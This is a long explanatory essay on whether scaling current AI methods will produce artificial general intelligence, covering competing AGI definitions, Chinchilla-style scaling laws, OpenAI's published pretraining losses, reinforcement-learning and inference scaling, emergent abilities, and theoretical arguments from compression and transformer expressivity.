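# Whether scaling current AI methods will produce artificial general intelligence, and what would follow if it does

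## The question, its terms and its two branches

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Most of the companies trying to build one are putting more and more computing power and data into large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Engineers call this scaling. Whether scaling will produce AGI is an open empirical question. If it does, a second question is whether the result will be harmful, and whether people will then regret having regulated it too little, too late, badly or too much.

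On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide for themselves, Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). So the disagreement is partly about words and partly about what current methods can do. Judging what they can do requires knowing roughly what they are.

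### How developers build a current system

A large language model begins as a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The bigger models have hundreds of billions of them. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network text from the internet, digitised books and other data, and it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). A procedure called gradient descent compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The network picks up whatever helps it predict, including rules of grammar and facts of chemistry, without anyone programming them in. To predict as well as today's models do, it has had to form complex internal representations of language, as the magazine Transformer explains in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions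 it isn't enough*.

The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, and a person, another model or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs) scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so good pretraining makes RL easier. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer argues that a model which completes a long proof once in 100 tries gives training something to reward, so the rate can climb to 10 in 100 and then to 90.

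Developers then freeze the parameters, but they can still get more out of the model by letting it work through intermediate steps at length before it answers. The computing power it uses while working is called inference compute. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of general reasoning, measured the effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scores 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. (The relation is not perfectly smooth: at the setting "none" it scored 35.2%, better than at "low".)

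Finally, the software around a model, called its harness, can give it tools to browse the web, operate other programs or run code. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run its own code, the model wrote a maze solver for a maze game, programs for combat and for moving guards, and a program to check its predictions against what happened on the board.

OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to do what people intend). It also told reporters that Astra's training run was its largest ever, using more than 100,000 graphics chips in Texas.

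### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that works largely on its own and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares that definition with Astra's launch figures: 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on automating workflows of several steps. These scores are high for a machine, but they don't measure whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work. The launch figures also left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, as TechRepublic pointed out in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. It is also unclear what evidence would show that a system meets the definition, since the charter doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make "most". Sarma,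 Bhatt and colleagues (2026) raise this difficulty in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates how well a system performs separately from how widely it can perform. It placed the frontier language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". What most people mean by AGI corresponds to a higher level, "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached then. This summary comes from Aguilera Briones (2026), *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, and the rating predates Astra.

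A third definition, in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), says that AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence, and scores each out of 10, for a total out of 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5's scores were uneven, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them.

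The published scores stop at GPT-5. But a system with no points for memory storage cannot score above 90, and the consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, observes that what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run". If so, Astra would fail. One objection is that the equal weights count quick reactions as much as reasoning. A mathematician with severe amnesia would also fail. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they want to measure likeness to a human mind and that their score does not directly predict automation.

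Sarma and colleagues list a stricter definition, used by some forecasters, under which AI must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A system that scores 41.4% on office workflows is very unlikely to meet it. Other definitions are much looser. Forrester declares Astra to be "competent AGI" by criteria it wrote down in August 2025, but its "competent" level requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, far less than DeepMind's level of the same name requires. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in spring 2026 that AGI already existed. R&D World reported that he meant an agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars.

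So the same system passes Forrester's test, passes the charter's test in Brockman's personal opinion, and almost certainly fails the two most demanding ones. ARC Prize, a case in between, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and needed fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of the levels. The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI because the games, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound.

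Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on paper. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. He chose and scored all the definitions himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the result is only an illustration. It does show that better test scores will not settle this part of the argument, because the definitions measure different things.

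### How the scaling hypothesis arose

Neural networks are older than the scaling hypothesis. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that learned by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. By the early 1970s the field had turned to hand-written rules. For one diagnostic program, according to Transformer, researchers questioned doctors about infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Learning networks eventually overtook the rule-based approach. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit computing power usually beat attempts to build in human understanding.

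The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen went further in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020). OpenAI's GPT-3 had just shown that a much larger language model could pick up new tasks from a few examples, and Gwern argued that still larger networks trained on more data would keep gaining general abilities without any new principle. The first widely used scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computing power, were published the same year. Looking back at the end of 2023, Patel thought the believers in scaling had the better record, because they had more or less described the progress that followed, while no sceptic had predicted a system that performed like GPT-4 yet understood nothing.

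Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of those believers, said in 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been the age of scaling and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had long argued that scaling laws are mere regularities, like Moore's law for chips, and in October 2025 he cited the disappointing reception of GPT-5 as a sign that they were fading. Astra weakens that evidence, but it does not refute Sutskever, since OpenAI credits both size and research on method.

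Sutton, too, has praised Marcus for his criticism of language models. This is less of a reversal than R&D World claims, because "The Bitter Lesson" recommends methods that learn through computation, and predicting human writing is only one of them.

### Three readings of one claim

Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "scaling yields AGI". On a narrow reading, developers need only apply current methods with more chips, more data and bigger networks. On a broad reading, they also keep improving the methods, as they have done all along. On an indirect reading, scaled systems never become AGI themselves but get good enough at AI research to invent whatever is missing.

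The narrow and broad readings imply very different rates of growth. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might come after AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold each year and that spending on it grows about 2.5-fold. Combined, these give a little under fourfold growth a year, which is all the narrow reading includes. Better algorithms multiply this by roughly three, mostly through many small changes. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for almost half of the growth.

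People who seem to contradict each other may therefore both be right. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denied the narrow reading when he said that human-level AI will not come "just by scaling LLMs". In 2023 Patel gave a 70% chance to the broad reading, in which scaling, algorithmic progress and better hardware together reach AGI by 2040. He gave the other 30% to the possibility that language models "and anything even roughly in that vein" fail, which would contradict that reading. The believer in Patel's essay also describes the indirect reading, in which millions of copies of a future model improve the code and the training data for the next one. If that happened, the believers could be right that scaling leads to AGI even if LeCun is right that scaled-up LLMs will not reach human level themselves.

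Reasoning models show why one has to specify in advance which reading one means. Patel's sceptic objected in 2023 that nobody had shown RL raising a model's underlying abilities; it only brought out what pretraining had already put there. He also estimated that pretraining was short of data by a factor of 100,000. Developers have since used RL to train models that reason at length before they answer, including the strongest systems of 2026. This counts as a success for the broad reading, because developers saw a limit coming, changed the recipe and carried on, but it counts against the narrow reading as it stood in 2023, because they did not build these models by enlarging pretraining alone.

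This success does not count heavily against the narrow reading, because RL depends so much on the model it starts from. Someone who first lists the current methods in 2026, with RL included, can count the same success in favor of that reading. A fair test therefore needs a list of methods fixed at a stated date. If the list now contains pretraining, RL, long reasoning and tools, and AGI turns out to need another mechanism, such as a way for models to keep learning after release, then the narrow reading was wrong. The indirect reading gains little support from this episode, because people devised the new training. It might gain a little from Astra, the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant part in supervising the training.

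### From capability to harm to regret

The second branch holds only if scaling yields AGI, that AGI is harmful, and people would regret the regulation they chose beforehand. Its probability is that of the first condition, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both. Someone who puts each of these at one half should put the whole branch at one in eight. A person can thus be fairly worried about each condition and still think it unlikely that all three will hold, though one in eight is a high probability for a serious catastrophe.

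Multiplying the links oversimplifies how they relate. Sarma and colleagues note that a system might count as AGI in the economic sense without pursuing goals independently, the trait that worries safety researchers. Dangerous abilities may also arrive before AGI on any definition, so a "no" at the first link would not mean that current systems are safe. OpenAI has rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, for example, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

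Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside one company, when it is widely used, and when it visibly affects society. Productivity gains in American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Regulators who wait for visible effects may have decades to act or almost no time, and they could be too late for a danger that arises inside the laboratory.

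Regret is the difference between the outcome of the choice people made and the outcome of the best choice available, judged once the facts are known. If AGI proves harmful and the rules were weak, people will wish they had been stricter. If AGI proves benign, or scaling stalls well short of it, strict rules will have delayed useful things to prevent a danger that never came. Badly designed rules can cause regret in either case, since they may burden developers without reducing the actual hazard. It can also be hard to show afterwards that a precaution was needed, because if it worked, the disaster didn't happen.

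If scaling fails, AGI might still be possible by another route. LeCun's company AMI Labs is working on "world models", systems that learn from observation how actions lead to consequences, and other start-ups are pursuing RL that relies far less on human text. Patel expected AGI to take much longer if language models failed. That would give governments more time, but the rules they wrote in that time might not suit the kind of system that eventually reached AGI.

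## Training experiments: what more computing power buys

To study the effect of more computing power, researchers train models that differ only in size and amount of data, and measure how the error in predicting text falls. The resulting scaling laws are regular enough that companies rely on them to plan large training runs. How much we can learn about AGI from these experiments depends on how reliably a fall in that error brings new abilities.

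### From small models to a formula

The usual measure of error is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over every token in a text. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 25% every time would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave it 100% every time would have a loss of 0.

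In a scaling-law experiment, researchers train models of several sizes, each on several amounts of text. For each combination, they try many hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training, such as how far each step adjusts the parameters. They keep the best runs, measure the loss on text the models have not seen, fit a curve and extend it to sizes nobody has trained yet.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

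L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term with N is the error from using too small a model, and the term with D is the error from using too little data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

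Hoffmann's team tested its conclusions by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those figures, the loss comes to 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or about 1.937. With ten times as many of each, it is 1.69 + 0.0382 + 0.0856, or about 1.814. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so this improvement takes a hundred times as much compute.

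The typical probability the model assigns to the right token (the geometric mean) rises only from 14.4% to 16.3%, but the part of the error above the floor halves, from 0.247 to 0.124. We can't tell from the formula which of these measures better indicates what the model can do.

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered the data points from one of the original plots and found that the formula fitted them badly with the published constants. Their corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The table gives the loss under both fits, calculated from the unrounded constants.

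| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |

Under the corrected fit, the hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.088, instead of the 0.123 predicted by the original fit. The correction also raises the floor by 0.127, slightly more than that entire original drop. So researchers can know quite well how the loss behaves near the models they have trained and still be unsure where it will level off.

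Such fits can also mislead in other ways. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who published the first widely used scaling laws, concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. Hoffmann's team later found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers had been building models too large for the text they trained them on. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show that the fit also depends on how thoroughly the models are tuned. They fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw an imprecise one, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

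Small models are more sensitive to training settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This mildly favors the case for scaling, since poor tuning probably caused some apparent failures of the scaling laws. But Lourie and colleagues also found that small errors compound when the curve is extrapolated, and they trust small experiments more for qualitative conclusions than for exact forecasts. Their largest model is about 260 times smaller than Chinchilla.

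A scaling law also describes a single combination of model design and training data, and developers keep changing both. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years and trained small models on the combinations. The better data sets cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and the better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent. If they multiply, the total saving is about 44-fold in six years, or nearly twofold a year, less than the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

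These runs used at most 10^19 operations, and training Chinchilla took about 60,000 times as many. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for big models, and that better designs mattered mostly because they made very large training runs practical. Even so, a good part of the progress in pretraining came from improvements that the narrow reading of the scaling hypothesis leaves out.

### The loss of OpenAI's own models

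Companies rarely disclose the loss of their best models, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for the company's base models since GPT-3.5. (A base model is the network after pretraining but before RL.) He wants developers to agree on limits tied to this measure. The test set is a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses are not comparable with Hoffmann's. Pachocki connects several of them with particular abilities. The middle column of the table converts each loss into a typical probability, again the geometric mean.

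| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 44% | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

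The decline sped up sharply in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the slower rate, but takes just under one at the faster rate.

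In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi, 2026) points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, yet OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time. He concludes that nearly all of that progress came from the training that follows pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. So people who said in 2024 or 2025 that pretraining had slowed down were right about OpenAI, although pretraining had not reached its limit.

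It is harder to say what caused the change in 2026. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent automation, though AI systems have already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The chart plots the fall against dates rather than training compute, so strictly speaking it does not show a scaling law. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training compute, and without it one cannot tell how much of the fall came from more chips and how much from better methods.

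The measurements may also be off, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. TheZvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict, so the figure for an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. An error of that size could hide a little over two years of improvement at the slow rate, and would account for part of the flat stretch. The tokenizer change would not explain a sharp fall among later models that share a tokenizer.

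OpenAI also concedes that the test set is small. According to TheZvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a good deal about scaling curves, is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. TheZvi doubts this but thinks it possible. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set, using the same tokenizer, and got 0.819. In a statement that TheZvi quotes, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, put that in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is somewhat reassuring that another developer can get a similar value on this test, but one model's result cannot confirm the shape of the curve.

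Code is also a problematic test because how well a model predicts it depends partly on the share of code in the training data, which developers adjust deliberately. If OpenAI's newer models were trained on much more code, their loss on this test would fall even if they had learned little else. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem when it calls code a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

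The loss cannot fall below a floor set by how unpredictable OpenAI's code is, and nobody knows where that floor is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only 13% if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects progress on the measure to slow near the floor while each small gain comes to mean more. He may well be right, but then a flattening curve could mean either that scaling is failing or that it is about to succeed, which makes the measure hard to use as evidence.

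### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which has scaling curves of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying them (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour). They tracked the share of held-out problems that a model solved as its training went on. The curve was S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep climb and then a ceiling. After C units of compute, the model has made this fraction of its total possible gain:

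1 / (1 + (M/C)^k)

M is the compute at which the model is halfway from its starting score to the ceiling, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose a model starts by solving 20% of the problems, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway after 1,000 GPU-hours, with k equal to 1. It solves 40% of the problems after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56.4% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000, so the last tenfold increase adds about three percentage points.

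However, different training recipes had different ceilings, and a larger base model had a higher one. A curve that levels off therefore shows the limit of one recipe on one model. For a given recipe and model, Khatri's team fitted a curve to the earlier part of a run and correctly predicted how it would continue, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates, from charts OpenAI published for its early reasoning models, that ten times as much RL training raises scores about as much as letting the model use three times as much inference compute. At that rate, matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes ten thousand times as much RL. Developers could afford such increases while RL was a tiny part of their budgets, but they cannot once RL costs as much as pretraining. However, a developer pays for training once, while longer thinking adds to the cost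 of every answer. Ord's estimate is also based on a few charts from a few models.

Benchmark results show how much capabilities improved in the early part of the curve, when adding compute was still cheap. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures of capability and finds strong evidence of faster progress in three. In the best fit, reasoning models made a one-off jump and also improved two to three times as fast as other models. One would expect such a jump from a new method that starts with almost no compute. The faster improvement is better evidence for scaling, though it cannot show how long companies can keep multiplying the compute.

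Gains from inference compute follow a similar pattern. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues let a model attempt each of a set of software problems many times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. The share of solved problems rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On average, each extra percentage point required about 15% more attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that results of this kind usually form a straight line between scores of about 20% and 80% when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, so the compute required grows exponentially with the score. It adds that repeated attempts are practical where somebody can easily check the answers. Much programming work meets this condition, but very little management work does.

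### Does lower loss bring new abilities?

In early December 2026, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI with his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has drawbacks as a limit. He compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

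| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Similarly, three successive Claude Sonnet models from Anthropic had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pretraining loss is therefore a bad way to rank models that have had different amounts of RL. But only two models in the table, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had no reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. This fits the scaling hypothesis, although two models are weak evidence.

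According to Lourie and colleagues, the link between loss and ability is much tighter when models learn from the same data. Earlier research found that such models have equal abilities when they have equal loss, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. This condition is easy to meet within one laboratory experiment, but OpenAI has surely not trained every model since GPT-3.5 on the same data, so the objection "correlation, not cause" has some force here. As TheZvi says of the mathematical results at 0.76, everything tends to improve over time, so loss can fall while ability jumps without one explaining the other.

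The model with the lower loss can even be the less accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this for perplexity, which is calculated from loss and depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 51% every time. It is always right, and its loss is 0.67. Another gives the right token 99% in four cases out of five and 20% in the fifth, where it gives a wrong token a higher probability. It is right only 80% of the time, but its loss is 0.33.

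Even where loss and ability move together, an ability may appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and performance jumped at 13 billion.

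Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits. If the model gets each digit right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. The model's accuracy on each digit improves gradually, but researchers who count only complete answers will see almost no progress and then a jump.

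This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter because an accountant, for example, needs the whole number to be right. The explanation helps forecasters only if they know in advance which gradual measure to watch. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* cites an older complaint that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard set of text. Better scoring also does not remove every irregularity. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the result depends on the probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one, and those probabilities need not change regularly as average loss falls. Lourie and colleagues report from earlier work that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

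Some sceptics went much further in 2024, arguing that scaling alone will almost certainly not produce AGI. Scaling laws cover only the prediction of the next token, they said, and no comparable law covers new abilities, so past gains give no good reason to expect more. Trends can also end without warning, they added, as the growth of processor clock speeds did in the 2000s. They are right about what scaling laws cover, but the lack of a law for new abilities should make people less sure in both directions, so it cannot by itself justify near-certainty that scaling will fail. The sceptics also thought that scaling might already be close to its end, and the progress of 2026 counts against that.

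### No known loss for AGI

Forecasting AGI from a scaling law requires knowing what loss an AGI would have, and nobody has a principled way to find that out. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, picks a threshold anyway, treating a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, as a stand-in for AGI. He uses Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 to derive a curve of MMLU-Pro scores, which reaches 90% at about 10^25 operations. Beyond that point the gains shrink quickly, and he concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

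But a percentage cannot go above 100, so any such curve must flatten, even if the models are still learning. The threshold is also arbitrary. Shukla estimates that Claude 4.1 used about 10^25 operations, and few people would call that model AGI. A different test, or a threshold of 99%, would have given a different amount of compute and perhaps the opposite conclusion.

Pachocki's forecast of new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is more modest and may be testable soon. At the rate of decline since February 2026, a developer would reach that range from 0.76 in about five or six months. But he says he does not know what the abilities will be, which makes the forecast hard to disprove. It would be a better test if OpenAI wrote down beforehand which tasks it expects a model at 0.70 to manage that a model at 0.76 cannot.

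## Theoretical arguments for and against

Scaling curves don't show what loss would correspond to AGI, so some researchers have used theoretical arguments to try to settle whether scaling will produce it. Proponents of scaling say that a good enough predictor of text would have to be generally intelligent. Several critics say that current methods have a limit that scaling cannot remove.

### Prediction as compression

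The argument that scaling is enough goes roughly like this:

1. Predicting data well is the same thing as compressing it well.
2. To compress varied data as far as possible, a system has to find the rules that produced the data.
3. A system that has found the rules behind most of what people write about can do nearly all cognitive work.
4. Scaling keeps improving prediction.

So enough scaling will produce AGI.

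The first premise is a mathematical result. A method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. It represents a text as a segment of the line between 0 and 1. At each token it keeps only a part of the current segment, and the size of that part is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came. If the model gave the first token a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/4, the remaining segment has a length of 1/8, and it takes about three binary digits to point to it. A well-predicted text leaves a long segment, which needs few digits. Apart from the unit, the number of digits is the model's total loss on the text, so developers who minimise loss are also maximising compression, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out. Chinchilla compresses data much better than standard programs such as gzip, according to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*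 (2025). (The recipient also needs a copy of Chinchilla, which at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes.)

Compressing data might require understanding it. For example, a file of a million additions and their answers becomes far smaller if the answers are replaced with a short program that adds. Whoever writes that program has captured how addition works.

Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction from the 1960s, takes this idea to its limit. It assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and the weight halves with each extra bit of length. A program that is ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The method then predicts what comes next by combining the programs' predictions according to these weights. Genewein and colleagues explain that no method makes fewer mistakes on average across all computable worlds,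 when simpler worlds are weighted more heavily. Adding a planner that picks the actions with the best expected results gives AIXI, a theoretical agent that is optimal in the same average sense.

Genewein's team sees pretraining on internet-scale data as an approximation to this ideal that is limited by resources but improves with scale. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) defends a similar view of how trained models pick the next token. If this view is right, current methods may face no fundamental obstacle to reaching very general intelligence. But Genewein and colleagues, with good reason, call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

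No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and even a version limited to short programs is impractical. There are about 10^30 programs exactly 100 bits long, a length equivalent to about a dozen characters of text. Spending one operation on each would take around two million times the compute used to train Chinchilla, and each additional bit of program length doubles that amount. Gradient descent avoids this search by gradually adjusting a single network, but it gives up Solomonoff induction's guarantee, because it may settle on a collection of rules of thumb that predict almost as well as the true rule. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) acknowledges that the known results connect prediction with compression only at an idealised level and do not guarantee anything about any particular language model.

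The data may also lack what the system has to learn. When two programs fit everything seen so far, even Solomonoff induction can only prefer the shorter one, which may be wrong. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) suspect that missing data already holds models back. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, which recommends small specialised models, they say that models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming. They suggest this may be because people have written down the necessary abstractions in those fields, while much of the best material in medicine, law and engineering sits in private company documents. Another explanation is that automatic checks make reinforcement learning easiest in mathematics and programming.

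Gaps in today's data may be temporary, because developers can buy private documents and have models produce new data by acting and observing the results. But the compression argument on its own applies only to predicting existing data. It supports the broad reading of the scaling hypothesis better than the narrow one, and even for the broad reading it provides no estimate of how much compute would be enough.

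### How much a transformer can compute per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes each token through the same number of layers however long the problem is. Some problems require more steps in sequence as they get longer. Critics argue that a transformer that has to answer immediately will therefore fail on such problems once they are long enough, whatever its parameters.

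Suppose somebody hides a ball under one of five cups and then repeatedly swaps cups. A person can follow the ball easily by remembering where it is after each swap. A transformer that reads the whole list of swaps and answers at once has no such running memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes earlier proofs that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle at any input length. The cup problem almost certainly lies outside that class, though the proof relies on a widely believed conjecture. Adding layers lets the model follow more swaps, but with any fixed number of layers it will fail on a long enough list.

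The limit changes when the model can write intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before it answers. Each token it writes goes back into its input, so the model can use the text as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the model's computational power grows with the number of steps. The table gives the approximate number of steps for an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

| Written steps for an input of length n | For 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can solve |
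|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC0 |
| log n | 10 | at most slightly more |
| n | 1,000 | anything that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups |
| n² | 1,000,000 | also whether a route exists through a network of one-way roads |
| any fixed power of n | varies | exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In their proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. It computes from the earlier tokens where the machine is on the tape and which symbol the machine last wrote there. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no cap on the number of tokens.

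Experiments also support this. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 test in which a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of a set of school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps, but only 5.2% after it was trained to answer directly.

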